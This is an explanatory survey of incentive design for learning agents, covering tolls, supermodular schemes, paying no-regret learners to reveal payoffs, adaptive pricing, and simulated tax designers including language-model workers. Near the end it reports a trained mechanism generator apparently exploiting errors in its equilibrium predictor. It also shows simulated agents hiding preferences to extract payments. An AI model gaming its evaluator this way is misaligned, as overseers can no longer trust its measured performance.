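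*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) extends the method to pollution, computer networks and commuters who choose when to drive. The last case is harder because early drivers can delay late ones, but not the reverse. Without tolls, this game has no potential function and drivers may never settle into an equilibrium. Sandholm shows that the tolls create a potential function, so they improve the equilibrium and ensure that learning leads to it.

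The guarantee needs total payoffs to form a concave function of behaviour, which rules out separate peaks. This holds in Sandholm's models of congestion and pollution, where agents harm each other, but often fails where agents benefit from making the same choice. In the stag hunt, when a share x of agents hunts stag, the average payoff is x² + 0.6(1 − x). It falls from 0.6 when nobody hunts stag to 0.51 when 30% do, then rises to 1 when everyone does. If a designer pays stag hunters for the extra benefit they bring to others compared with hunting hare, their payoff rises from x to 2x. This lowers the tipping point from 60% to 30%, but a population that starts below 30% still ends up hunting hare.

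Mistakes can help the designer here. Sandholm considers agents who usually choose the best action but sometimes choose a worse one, and who are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it loses them. If agents receive or pay the value of their effect on others, and mistakes are rare enough, then in the long run the population spends nearly all its time where total payoffs are highest. In the stag hunt, that is the Stag equilibrium. However, the designer pays each stag hunter 1 per round there, five times the subsidy of 0.2 that was enough to make Stag risk-dominant. The payment is larger because it follows a general rule that works even when the designer doesn't know the agents' private preferences. Reaching the Stag equilibrium can also take an extremely long time, because the population may first have to leave the Hare equilibrium through chance mistakes.

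### Learning that circles an equilibrium

Even with the right toll, drivers can miss the target if they react too abruptly. Suppose every driver takes the road that was cheaper the day before. If everyone used the narrow road yesterday, it cost 2 including the toll, so today everyone takes the wide road. The narrow road is then empty and free, so tomorrow everyone goes back to it. On average, half the trips are on each road, as the designer intended, but the average delay is still 1 hour because all the drivers are on the same road each day.

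Sandholm's theorem does not cover these drivers because their behaviour jumps instead of changing smoothly. If only a tenth of them reconsider their choice each day, the share on the narrow road ends up between 45% and 55%, and the average delay stays within 0.0025 hours of the minimum. A designer may therefore do better by slowing the drivers' response than by changing the toll.

In other games, agents can cycle forever even if they move one at a time. Suppose there are two technologies, and a large firm wants to use a different one from a small firm, while the small firm wants to match the large firm. In the only equilibrium, each firm chooses at random with equal probability. If they take turns switching to their best reply, the large firm moves away, the small firm follows, and this repeats forever. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, as in equilibrium, so the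 directness gap from the previous section would be zero even though the next move is always predictable. Auditors and offenders can cycle in a similar way.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer generated random games to find out when learning converges. Cycles of best replies predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge. Experiments with people support some of those algorithms, so a designer could check for such cycles before introducing a scheme.

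### Making actions reinforce each other

Learning is more likely to settle down in supermodular games, where an agent that raises its action never makes it less worthwhile for the others to raise theirs. Chen and Gazzale (2004) explain in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria* that many forms of learning in these games lead into the range between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, such learning must end there. The stag hunt is also supermodular, because Stag becomes more attractive as others choose it. But its lowest equilibrium is Hare and its highest is Stag, so a designer cannot use this result to predict which one agents will reach.

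Chen and Gazzale tested the idea in an experiment with 324 students at the University of Michigan. In each round, a producer was paired with a neighbour harmed by its production. The producer set the compensation the neighbour would receive per unit, and the neighbour set the tax the producer would pay per unit. Both chose a whole number from 0 to 40. The producer then learned the tax and decided how much to produce. Each side also paid a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the two numbers. In equilibrium, both choose 16 and the producer makes the efficient 320 units, a third of what it would make without the scheme.

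The researchers varied the neighbour's penalty rate, which changes how people learn but leaves the equilibrium price at 16 for both players. Without a penalty, the neighbour's best price is 24 minus half the producer's price, so it falls as the producer's price rises. The producer does best by always matching the neighbour's price. If both start at 24 and reply to each other's last price, the neighbour's price drops to 12, stays there for a round, and then rises to 18. It keeps overshooting 16, by less each time. At a penalty rate of 20, the game becomes supermodular, and the neighbour's best price is 16 whatever price the producer sets. At a rate of 40, the neighbour's best price is 12 plus a quarter of the producer's price, so both prices approach 16 from the same side.

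The experiment had 27 sessions of 60 rounds, each with 12 participants randomly paired anew each round. The table covers the 18 sessions in which the producer's own penalty rate was 20, and shows how often participants named the equilibrium price in the last 20 rounds.

| Neighbour's penalty rate | Neighbour names 16 | Neighbour names 15–17 | Producer names 16 | Producer names 15–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
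| 0 | 6.2% | 30.2% | 5.3% | 29.8% |
| 18 | 19.8% | 60.6% | 13.3% | 45.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 57.8% | 24.5% | 47.8% |
| 40 | 32.1% | 65.0% | 21.7% | 44.2% |

Raising the rate from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased how often both sides named exactly 16, and how often the neighbour came within 1 of it. Raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference at the 5% level. So a designer doesn't seem to need a fully supermodular game, and gains little by raising the rate far beyond the threshold. According to Chen and Gazzale, simulations suggest that most of these differences would persist in the long run.

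Convergence was still far from complete. At a rate of 20, neighbours did not have to predict anything to find their best price, yet they chose it only 27.5% of the time. Missing the equilibrium price by 1 cost a neighbour only about 1.4 cents. The share of neighbours who named 16 ranged from 1.7% to 48.3% across the five sessions at this rate. With so much variation between groups, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the higher rates.

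A designer can sometimes make an existing scheme supermodular without changing the outcome it is meant to produce. Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, proves that this is possible when payoffs are linear in money and there is a limit to how strongly one agent's higher action discourages the others from raising theirs. The neighbour's penalty in Chen and Gazzale's experiment works this way because it outweighs the neighbour's reason to lower its price when the producer raises its own.

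But supermodularity may be the wrong goal. Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, study schemes meant to produce the outcome of a competitive market, or to share the cost of a public good according to how much each person values an additional unit. They argue for contractive schemes instead, in which the best replies to two sets of choices differ by less than the choices themselves. Repeated best replies therefore converge to a single equilibrium, which rules out persistent cycles and multiple equilibria.

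Healy and Mathevet prove that no scheme for these purposes can be contractive if each agent reports only one number. If agents report additional numbers, a scheme can be contractive, and its payments can also balance while the agents are still learning.

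## Setting incentives when agents' preferences are unknown

A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs cannot check whether the target is an equilibrium, as the payment rule requires. If the target is not an equilibrium, the designer also cannot work out how much it would have to keep paying. Agents may be unwilling to reveal their payoffs, and agents that are still learning may not know them. In either case, the designer has to infer the payoffs from how the agents respond to incentives.

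### Learning payoffs by paying for actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that a designer can do this with any no-regret learners. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and shares some authors with the steering paper discussed earlier.

A designer who doesn't know an agent's preferences can try to infer them by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, but a learning agent may not switch as soon as that action becomes the better one. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per round from action A and 0.4 from action B, and learns by multiplicative weights, which gives more weight to the action with the higher total so far. After 1,000 rounds without payments, A's total is ahead by 400. If the designer then pays 0.5 per round for B, B earns 0.1 more per round than A and needs 4,000 rounds to catch up.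 A designer who checked after 1,000 rounds of payments would wrongly conclude that the agent values A over B by more than 0.5.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the designer play a zero-sum game against the agent, in which the agent tries to maximise its reward and the designer tries to minimise it. The designer offers a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, and the two payments must add up to 2. The designer's best choice is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which gives the agent 1.6 for either action. Under any other split, the agent could earn more than 1.6 from one of the actions. The payment for B is 0.4 higher than the payment for A, which is how much more the agent earns from A without payments.

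The designer can find this split without knowing the payoffs. It starts by offering 1 for each action, and after every round it lowers the payment for the action the agent took:

p(t+1) = Π[p(t) − ηx(t)], with η = √(m/T)

Here p(t) is the list of payments, x(t) has a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for the others, m is the number of actions, and T is the number of rounds. Π moves the result to the nearest payments within the limits. When T is 20,000, η is 0.01, so each round the payment for the action taken falls by 0.005 and the payment for the other action rises by 0.005.

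Suppose the agent always picks the action with the higher total so far. It plays A for about 80 rounds, while the payment for A falls from 1 to about 0.6. By then B's total has caught up with A's, so the agent switches to B and the payment for A rises back towards 1. The payments keep rising and falling, but the payment for A averages about 0.8 and the payment for B about 1.2.

The average payment is reliable for other no-regret learners too. Constant payments of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B would give the agent 1.6 per round whichever action it chose. The designer's updating rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so over 20,000 rounds the agent averages at most 0.003 more than 1.6. If the agent's regret is at most √T, which is 141, then always choosing the same action would have raised its average by at most another 0.007. The average payments are therefore at most 0.81 for A and 1.21 for B. Since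 the two add up to 2, neither can be more than 0.01 too low.

The agent's behaviour reveals only how its payoff differs between its own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer would learn that each agent gains 1 by defecting, but not that cooperating gives the partner an extra 2, because the partner gets that benefit whichever action the partner takes. The designer therefore still needs its own view of which outcomes are good.

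### Several agents

When there are several agents, the gain from an action can depend on what the others do. The designer therefore studies one agent at a time and fixes the actions of the others by sending each a signal that names an action and paying 2 for obeying it. No payoff in the game exceeds 1, so obeying is better by at least 1. The agent under study receives its own signal, and the designer adjusts the payments to that agent as before. In the stag hunt this takes four phases, because the designer has to study each hunter once with a partner who hunts stag and once with one who hunts hare.

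The signals also separate each agent's experiences. Without them, an agent could build up a large negative regret while the designer was studying another agent. The no-regret condition would then not constrain its behaviour until its regret rose back to zero. The proof requires each agent to have little regret under every signal separately, as in Yorulmaz and Başar's scheme. It is an open question whether payments alone would be enough with several agents.

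The number of rounds grows as a polynomial in M divided by ε², where M is the number of possible combinations of actions and ε is the error the designer will accept. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. M grows exponentially with the number of agents: two agents with two actions each have 4 combinations, and 20 such agents have more than a million. No method can avoid this growth if the designer wants to learn the whole game, because each round reveals only one combination of actions.

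Learning preferences is also expensive. In the example with A and B, the designer pays about 1 per round, or 20,000 in total. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the total payment has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one fewer agent. Their example includes an agent whose preferred action hides what the others want, so the designer has to pay that agent to choose another action in every round spent studying the others.

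### Steering after learning

Once the designer has estimated the agents' payoffs, it computes the plan of recommendations and payments that maximizes its objective minus the payments. It then steers the agents to this plan by paying them to follow it and protecting them against each other's deviations, as in the known-payoff scheme. An extra payment of 2ε covers the errors in its estimates.

A designer can steer agents to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose it values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 5 per round and other outcomes at zero. After learning that each agent gains 1 by defecting, it can pay each of them slightly more than 1 to cooperate and keep almost 3. If it valued mutual cooperation at only 1.5, it would offer no payments, because they would total more than 2.

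Over T rounds, the designer's average result falls short of the best possible plan's by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4), including losses incurred while learning the payoffs. Even a designer who knew every payoff from the start could not guarantee a better long-run result than that plan, so not knowing the payoffs delays the result but doesn't lower what the designer can eventually achieve. With many agents, though, the delay could be longer than the game.

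### Steering through the designer's own moves

A designer who cannot pay may still influence a learner by playing the game with it. In the following example, each cell gives the designer's payoff and then the learner's.

| Designer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is dominant for the designer, but if it always plays Up, the learner plays Left and the designer earns 2. If it plays Down 51% of the time, Right becomes the learner's better action, and the designer averages 3.49. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to its best strategy and the other responds to it. Here the designer commits to playing Up and Down equally often and averages 3.5, assuming the learner breaks ties in the designer's favour.

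Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied this problem for a designer who knows the learner's payoffs. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, such a designer cannot count on more than the Stackelberg payoff against no-regret learners in general. It can earn more if it knows that the learner uses a "mean-based" algorithm (such as multiplicative weights), which nearly always plays the actions with the best record so far.

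The designer's problem is much harder if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs. If the learner earned only 0.5 when Right meets Down, the designer would have to play Down more than two thirds of the time to get the learner to play Right. Playing Down 51% of the time would leave the learner on Left and earn the designer only 1.49. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a designer cannot learn to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium if all it knows is that the learner has no regret. They show that it can if the learner uses an ascent algorithm, which moves the learner's strategy in the direction that raises its payoff, or a related method called stochastic mirror ascent, with settings the designer knows. Either way, the designer works out the learner's payoffs from how its strategy changes.

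The positive result above assumes that the designer can pay separately for each action, and this impossibility result does not. Such payments can offset any difference between two actions, so the designer can always find the payment that makes the agent indifferent. Without them, the designer can only change the learner's payoffs through its own moves, in the ways the game allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a learner defects whether it gains 0.1 or 1 by doing so, and the designer cannot find out which by changing its own play.

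### Adjusting prices while the agents settle

Many incentive problems are about how much agents do, such as how much electricity a household uses. Control theorists study these problems as adaptive incentive design. Agent i chooses an amount x(i), bears a private cost and pays a price p(i) per unit, where a negative price is a subsidy. The designer doesn't know the private costs but can calculate a social cost, Φ, from the agents' actions.

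Designers usually look for better prices by estimating how the agents' equilibrium would respond to each change, which depends on the private costs. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, propose a "social-gradient" method that avoids this step. The designer raises an agent's price when more activity by that agent would increase the social cost, and lowers it when more activity would reduce it. The agents learn at the same time:

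x(k+1) = x(k) + a(k)[f(x(k), p(k)) − x(k)]

p(k+1) = p(k) + b(k)∇Φ(x(k))

In the first equation, the agents move a fraction a(k) of the way towards f, the response their learning rule gives. The designer doesn't need to know f. In the second equation, ∇Φ lists how much the social cost would rise with a little more of each agent's activity, and b(k) sets the size of the price change. The designer skips any change that would take the prices outside a set it knows to be safe.

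Suppose a household uses x units of electricity, where x is between 0 and 2, and has a private cost of (x − 1)². Without a price it uses 1 unit, and at price p it uses 1 − p/2. The social cost is (x − 0.6)²/2, so its gradient is x − 0.6. If the household settles after every price change and b is 0.5, the price rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.35, and approaches 0.8, where the household uses 0.6 units. The designer only has to see that the household is still using more than 0.6 units.

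With several agents, a higher price for one can change what the others do. When the agents have settled and the designer changes prices in the direction g = ∇Φ, the social cost changes at the rate gᵀSg, where the matrix S describes how the agents' equilibrium responds to prices. The method works because this rate is negative whenever g is not zero, provided that each agent's cost depends strongly enough on its own action compared with its effects on others. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that behaviour and prices converge to the social optimum under four conditions:

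- The private costs satisfy this requirement, which also ensures that each set of prices has exactly one equilibrium.
- The social cost is smooth and strongly convex, and its minimum is not at the edge of what the agents can do.
- At any fixed prices in the safe set, the agents' learning leads to the equilibrium from every starting point.
- The sums of a(k) and of b(k) are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, and b(k)/a(k) falls to zero.

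Step sizes of a(k) = k^(−0.6) and b(k) = 1/k satisfy the last condition. With these steps, the designer moves more and more slowly relative to the agents, which is why researchers call this a two-timescale method. Neither step size shrinks so fast that the designer or the agents stop short of the optimum.

The first condition excludes games like the stag hunt, where the outcome also depends on where the agents start. The designer also needs to start in the safe set, which depends on private costs it doesn't know. For the household, prices between −0.3 and 1.9 are safe. The paper suggests that a cautious estimate of the safe set may partly meet this requirement.

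In simulations, a five-player network game and a two-player game converged as the theorem predicts. When the designer adjusted prices almost as fast as the agents learned, it reacted to behaviour that had not settled, which distorted the prices. When it adjusted them much more slowly, the prices were further from the optimum at the end of the simulation. The theorem covers only the limit and gives no speed of convergence.

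### Learning preferences and setting prices together

Three other schemes from 2026 estimate the agents' preferences and set prices in a single loop. They are called no-regret schemes, where regret is how much worse the designer does than one who knew all the preferences from the start. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang presented two of them, in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (April 2026) and *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (June 2026). *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions have lasting effects on a shared environment.

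In some rounds of the April and June schemes, the designer sets random prices and uses the agents' responses to estimate their cost functions. In the others, it sets the prices that would be right if its estimates were correct. It returns to random prices whenever it has too little information for the number of rounds played. In the June scheme, the number of random rounds in a total of T grows roughly as √T log T, which for a million rounds is about 1.4% of the total, up to a constant factor. The October scheme adds a random component to the prices in every season and shrinks it over time.

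| | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer observes | Exact responses and a noisy record of prices | The same, or responses that include random disturbances | A noisy record of the environment and all actions |
| Assumptions about agents | Costs depend only on their own actions; they choose the best response at once | Costs can depend on others' actions; they play the only equilibrium at once | Costs are quadratic; they play the only equilibrium of each season |
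| What is guaranteed | Average squared distance from the target falls as T^(−1/3) | Average squared excess social cost falls as T^(−1/2) | Average excess social cost and average net payments fall to zero |
| What was simulated | Three agents, 100 runs | Three agents, 10 runs; two agents with a wrong cost model | Pollution that crosses borders |

The rates in the table ignore logarithmic factors and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. In October's scheme, the rate depends on n, the number of variables that describe the shared environment. With the best choice of settings, the bound on excess social cost falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) over H seasons. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one variable and about 2 million times as many with ten.

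The June and October schemes also control how much money changes hands. June's designer can adjust each agent's bill by a fixed amount without affecting behaviour. The household that pays 0.8 per unit and uses 0.6 units could receive a fixed refund of 0.48, so that it pays nothing overall at the target. In October's scheme, taxes on some agents pay for subsidies to others, and the total approaches balance on average.

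Random disturbances in the agents' responses would bias the usual estimates, so June's designer issues each random price three times and combines the separate responses. It has no similar correction for a wrong model of the agents' costs. In the simulation where the designer approximated non-polynomial costs with polynomials, the error in its prices levelled off above zero.

All three schemes avoid the problem of slow learners by assuming that the agents already know their best responses. An agent still adjusting to earlier prices would distort the estimates, much as the agent using multiplicative weights misled the designer who raised its payment for B. The social-gradient method allows for slow learning and needs no formula for private costs. But it gives no rate of convergence, and its measure of social cost cannot include the agents' private costs.

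### Agents that hide their preferences

An agent may realise that its responses today will determine its terms tomorrow. For example, a worker may hold back if good results lead to a higher target next year. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, the traditional solution is a mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile, but it is limited to one-shot interactions and depends heavily on the model.

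The agent that earns 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B can conceal its preferences without earning less. Suppose the designer wants B and will pay just enough to get it after estimating the difference between the agent's earnings from the two actions. If the agent plays A for the first 80 rounds and then alternates between the two actions, the payments settle near 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B, so the designer estimates the difference as 0.8 instead of 0.4. The agent averages 1.6 per round during the learning phase, the same as if it had been honest. Afterwards, it receives 0.8 per round for playing B, twice what it needs.

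Exaggerating carries little risk for the agent. If B is worth only 0.7 more than A to the designer, the designer will give up on B, and the agent will play A and earn 0.8. An honest agent would have earned about the same, since the designer would have paid it 0.4 to play B. The designer loses the 0.7 gain from B, which was more than the 0.4 it would have had to pay.

A no-regret learner would not do this. While the agent alternates, B earns 1.8 per round and A earns 1.4, so the agent's regret grows by 0.2 per round and reaches about 4,000 over 20,000 rounds, far above the limit of √T, which is about 141. Small misrepresentations are still possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove their minimum number of rounds using agents that behave as if their payoffs were slightly different. Under the same regret limit, such an agent could misstate a payoff by about 0.0035 over 20,000 rounds, and no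 designer could detect it.

Agents can also manipulate prices that adjust gradually. If the household from the earlier example looked ahead, it could use 0.5 units for six rounds. With b at 0.5, the designer would lower the price from 0 to −0.3, the lowest safe price. The household could then use 0.6 units forever, which is what the designer wants, so the designer would have no reason to change the price. The household would receive 0.18 per round instead of paying 0.48. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the household moves towards its best response to the current price, which at −0.3 would be 1.15 units.

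A designer could remove agents' motive to conceal their preferences by basing each agent's terms only on what the designer learns from the other agents. This requires a population of similar agents that don't coordinate their responses. It also makes the terms less accurate, because a payment based on the average of the other agents is too small for an agent that is unusually reluctant to adopt the target behavior, and larger than necessary for one that is less reluctant than average.

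## Incentive schemes learned in simulation

The proofs for the payment and price rules described so far each cover only certain games and kinds of agents. For a more complex setting, such as a whole economy, a designer can instead simulate the agents, try incentive schemes on them and keep the one that works best. This nests one learning problem inside another, because the agents learn how to behave under a given scheme while the designer's algorithm learns which scheme to set by scoring the resulting behaviour.

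### Why the search is expensive

Let θ stand for the settings of the scheme, such as a list of tax rates, and σ(θ) for the agents' behaviour once they have adapted to it. The designer wants the θ that maximises V(θ, σ(θ)), where V might be total welfare, or the designer's profit after payments. The standard way to train a neural network is to calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the score, and then to adjust the settings accordingly. Here that effect has two parts:

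dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂σ)(dσ/dθ)

The first part is the direct effect, such as the extra cost of a higher bonus if nobody changes their behaviour. The second part is the effect of the agents' response, which requires dσ/dθ and takes a lot of computation. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) describes two existing methods. One runs the agents' learning until it converges and then works backwards through every step. The other uses equations that hold at equilibrium, but requires inverting a matrix that grows with the square of the size of the game. Both generally assume that the game has only one equilibrium.

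Sometimes a small change in an incentive does not affect the agents' final behaviour, so it does not show the designer which way to adjust the incentive. In the stag hunt, if 10% of a population of imitators hunt stag at the start, everyone ends up hunting hare if the subsidy is below 0.5 and stag if it is above 0.5. A designer who compared subsidies of 0.30 and 0.31 would see the same final behaviour and have no hint that a large enough subsidy would work.

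### Taxes learned alongside the taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trains the designer and the agents at the same time, so the agents don't have to learn from scratch for each new scheme. In its simulated economy, four or ten agents collect wood and stone on a grid, trade them and build houses for income. The agents differ in building skill, which the designer cannot see. Each run has ten tax years of 100 steps. The designer sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the agents share the revenue equally.

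Training the agents and the tax designer at the same time is unstable, because a change in taxes alters how the agents should behave, and their new behaviour alters which taxes look best. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), first trained the agents without taxes. It then continued training with taxes for 400 million samples, raising the highest permitted rate from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million. The 2021 version exposed the agents to random tax rates early on, so that they could already respond to many schedules when the designer started to learn.

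The researchers compared the learned taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal when each agent makes a single decision and agents don't affect each other. In an economy of that kind, the learned taxes matched the formula. In the grid economy with four agents, they beat it by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low-income agents, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The formula did worse because it doesn't account for trade. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought fewer materials, and the poorer agents who sold them earned less.

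High earners also learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. Suppose a tax takes 40% of the first 100 coins earned each year and nothing above that. An agent who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40. The learned taxes still outperformed the alternatives despite this avoidance. The researchers did not observe it under a US-style schedule, where rates rise with income.

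These gains come from agents that had trained alongside the designer, so they don't show how the same taxes would work on agents that learn differently. The best schedule also varied with the map and the number of agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and on agents being limited to the actions in the model. An agent that could hide income, for instance, might undo the advantage. Zheng and colleagues consider the results unready for real policy.

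### Agents that reward each other

The designer can also be one of the agents. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each such agent uses a neural network to set a reward for each of the other agents based on what they do, but never for itself. It calculates how a reward will change the recipient's next learning step, and how that change will affect the designing agent's own payoff.

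Suppose the partner in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability q and adjusts q in proportion to what it would gain by cooperating, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the agent offers a reward r for cooperating, the partner's next q is q + 0.1(r − 1), because without the reward it would earn 1 more by defecting. Raising r by 1 therefore raises the next q by 0.1. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, so the agent's expected payoff rises by 0.2 per round, before subtracting the reward.

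Looking only one learning step ahead lets the agent calculate dσ/dθ with little compute, but the agent has to know how its partner learns. If the partner's learning rate were 0.01, the agent would overestimate the effect of its reward tenfold. The basic version of the method assumes a perfect model of the other agents' parameters and learning steps. A more realistic version has to estimate these from the other agents' behaviour.

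### Language models as taxpayers and designer

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the tax problem with language models. The designer and up to 100 workers all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each worker had a persona, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and chose how many hours to work. At the start of each tax year, the designer could move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the designer and workers could learn only from the records in their prompts.

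The designer did much better when it gave workers time to adapt. Welfare reached 62% of the estimated optimum with tax years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128. Doubling the year to 256 steps brought no further gain. The number of tax years doesn't explain the difference, because the designer had 39 with the shortest years and only 23 with the longest. Workers' earnings and hours took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. The social-gradient method in the previous section also gives agents time to adapt, by changing prices more slowly than they learn.

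The wording of the designer's prompt mattered about as much. Welfare fell from 85% to 63% of the optimum when the researchers removed the instruction to settle on the best schedule found, and to 78% when they removed the instruction to explore.

Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez's taxes, but the Saez schedules did better in their results in both settings they tested. With the seven US tax brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates. A conventional search that started from that schedule and tried variations on it raised welfare by 114%.

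In another test, the workers voted each year on who should set the taxes. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Every agent in these experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger or smaller model could change how fast the agents learn and the level of welfare.

### One network for many games

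Thoma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the equilibrium of a game from its payoffs, so they don't need to simulate the agents' learning. They then fix this network and train a second one, the mechanism generator, which takes a description of a problem as input and sets the incentives. Calculating how a change in payoffs alters the first network's prediction is quick, so dσ/dθ takes little compute. Once trained, the generator can set incentives for a new game immediately, without another search.

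The method needs a single equilibrium for each game that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Thoma and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria, in which agents receive recommendations they have no reason to disobey. They relax this condition so that an agent could gain at most 0.01 by disobeying, and choose the most random distribution of recommendations that satisfies it. They also test coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents must decide whether to obey before seeing the recommendation.

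For each of three tasks, they trained a generator on two-player games of different sizes, from 2 actions per player up to 12 in the scheduling task and 16 in the other two:

- In contract design, the designer pays two agents according to an outcome, without seeing what either did. Their example is a father who comes home to find the Christmas tree standing, burnt down or not set up, and doesn't know which of his children helped.
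- In machine scheduling, the designer taxes agents who choose where to run their jobs, so that the busiest machine finishes sooner.
- In the inverse problem, the designer constructs a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of behaviour.

The researchers scored the incentives twice, once at the equilibrium their network predicted and once at the equilibrium from an exact solver.

| Task and measure | Correlated: predicted | Correlated: exact | Coarse: predicted | Coarse: exact |
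|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in designer's profit | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Inverse problem: distance from target (0.400 for a naive answer) | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The incentives helped on average in every case, but much less under the exact solver. When that solver was used with correlated equilibria, the contracts left the designer worse off than no contracts in 48% of games. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to exploit errors in the predicted equilibria, and suggest that training the predictor further on the generator's own games could fix this.

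The test games were new random draws, so the generator transfers to games it has not seen, at least when they resemble those in training. The tests included no learning agents, so it is unknown whether the generator also works for them. Learners may not play the most random equilibrium. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium has exactly one agent hunting stag in more than 40% of rounds, whereas imitators end up all hunting stag or all hunting hare. Thoma and colleagues argue that the most random plan is a cautious choice for contracts, since it never gives the most optimistic estimate of the designer's profit. But a cautious estimate can still be wrong about which outcome the population will settle on.

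The method also needs a lot of computation when there are many agents, because the amount grows with the number of combinations of their actions. The same is true when a designer learns a whole game by paying the agents.

### When the designer doesn't know how agents learn

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a designer is wrong about the learning rule. Their agents are Markovian, meaning that an agent's next strategy depends only on its current strategy and current payoffs, including any payments. The replicator equation is one such rule. The designer has a list of rules the agents might follow and can simulate each one any number of times, but it gets only one run of T rounds with the real agents.

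Before that run, the designer trains a payment strategy to maximise

average over the rules on the list of E[w · G − (C(1) + … + C(T))]

Here G rates the agents' final behaviour, C(t) is the payment in round t, and w sets how much the designer will pay to get closer to the target. The payments can depend on everything the agents have done so far, so the strategy can raise them if the agents turn out to respond slowly. Huang and colleagues prove that if w is large enough and some strategy can bring the agents close enough to the target under every rule on the list, the best strategy under this formula also brings them close.

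The first experiments used a version of the stag hunt in which Stag spreads only if its probability starts above two thirds. When the designer knew the learning rule, it led the agents to Stag from starting points that would otherwise have ended in Hare. In a second version, the agents were neural networks that moved around a small grid to reach a stag or hares. The designer got them to hunt the stag together even though it observed only their recent moves.

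The researchers then made the designer unsure of the agents' average learning rate, which was either 0.7 or 1.0. They compared two strategies, each trained for one of the rates, with a third that adjusted its payments as it learned which rate was more likely. A run succeeded if the agents' total payoff ended within 0.01 of the maximum.

| Strategy trained for | Slow agents: success | Slow agents: total payment | Fast agents: success | Fast agents: total payment |
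|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agents (0.7) | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Fast agents (1.0) | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Both, adjusting to the agents | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The strategy trained on fast agents nearly always failed on agents that learned only 30% more slowly. The strategy trained on slow agents succeeded with fast ones but cost 46% more than necessary. The adjusting strategy saved most of that extra cost with fast agents, but failed more often with slow agents than the strategy trained on them. A designer who cares mainly about reaching the target might therefore do better to assume slow agents and accept the higher cost. The adjusting strategy also observed a sample of the agents' learning rates in every round, information that real designers would rarely have.

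In the last experiment, the designer wanted ten agents all to choose the same action. Some were "avaricious", meaning that they learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Each agent had one of three possible thresholds for this behaviour, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Avaricious agents learn like the others when payments are below their threshold, so small payments don't reveal them. Huang and colleagues trained a separate strategy to choose payments that would expose the differences. With this strategy, the designer identified the agents' types almost perfectly within 30 rounds, compared with more than 300 using random payments. The designer then did almost as well as one that had known the types from the start.

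The guarantee assumes that the agents' true learning rule is on the designer's list. The avaricious agents meet this assumption because they follow a fixed rule that the list includes, but an agent that invented its own way to prolong the payments would not. Huang and colleagues suggest that when the designer knows little about the agents, a neural network flexible enough to represent almost any learning rule would be a safer choice. They acknowledge that their method of identifying the true rule would then be inefficient, and that faster methods would lack the guarantee.

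## Audits, penalties and gaming of the measure

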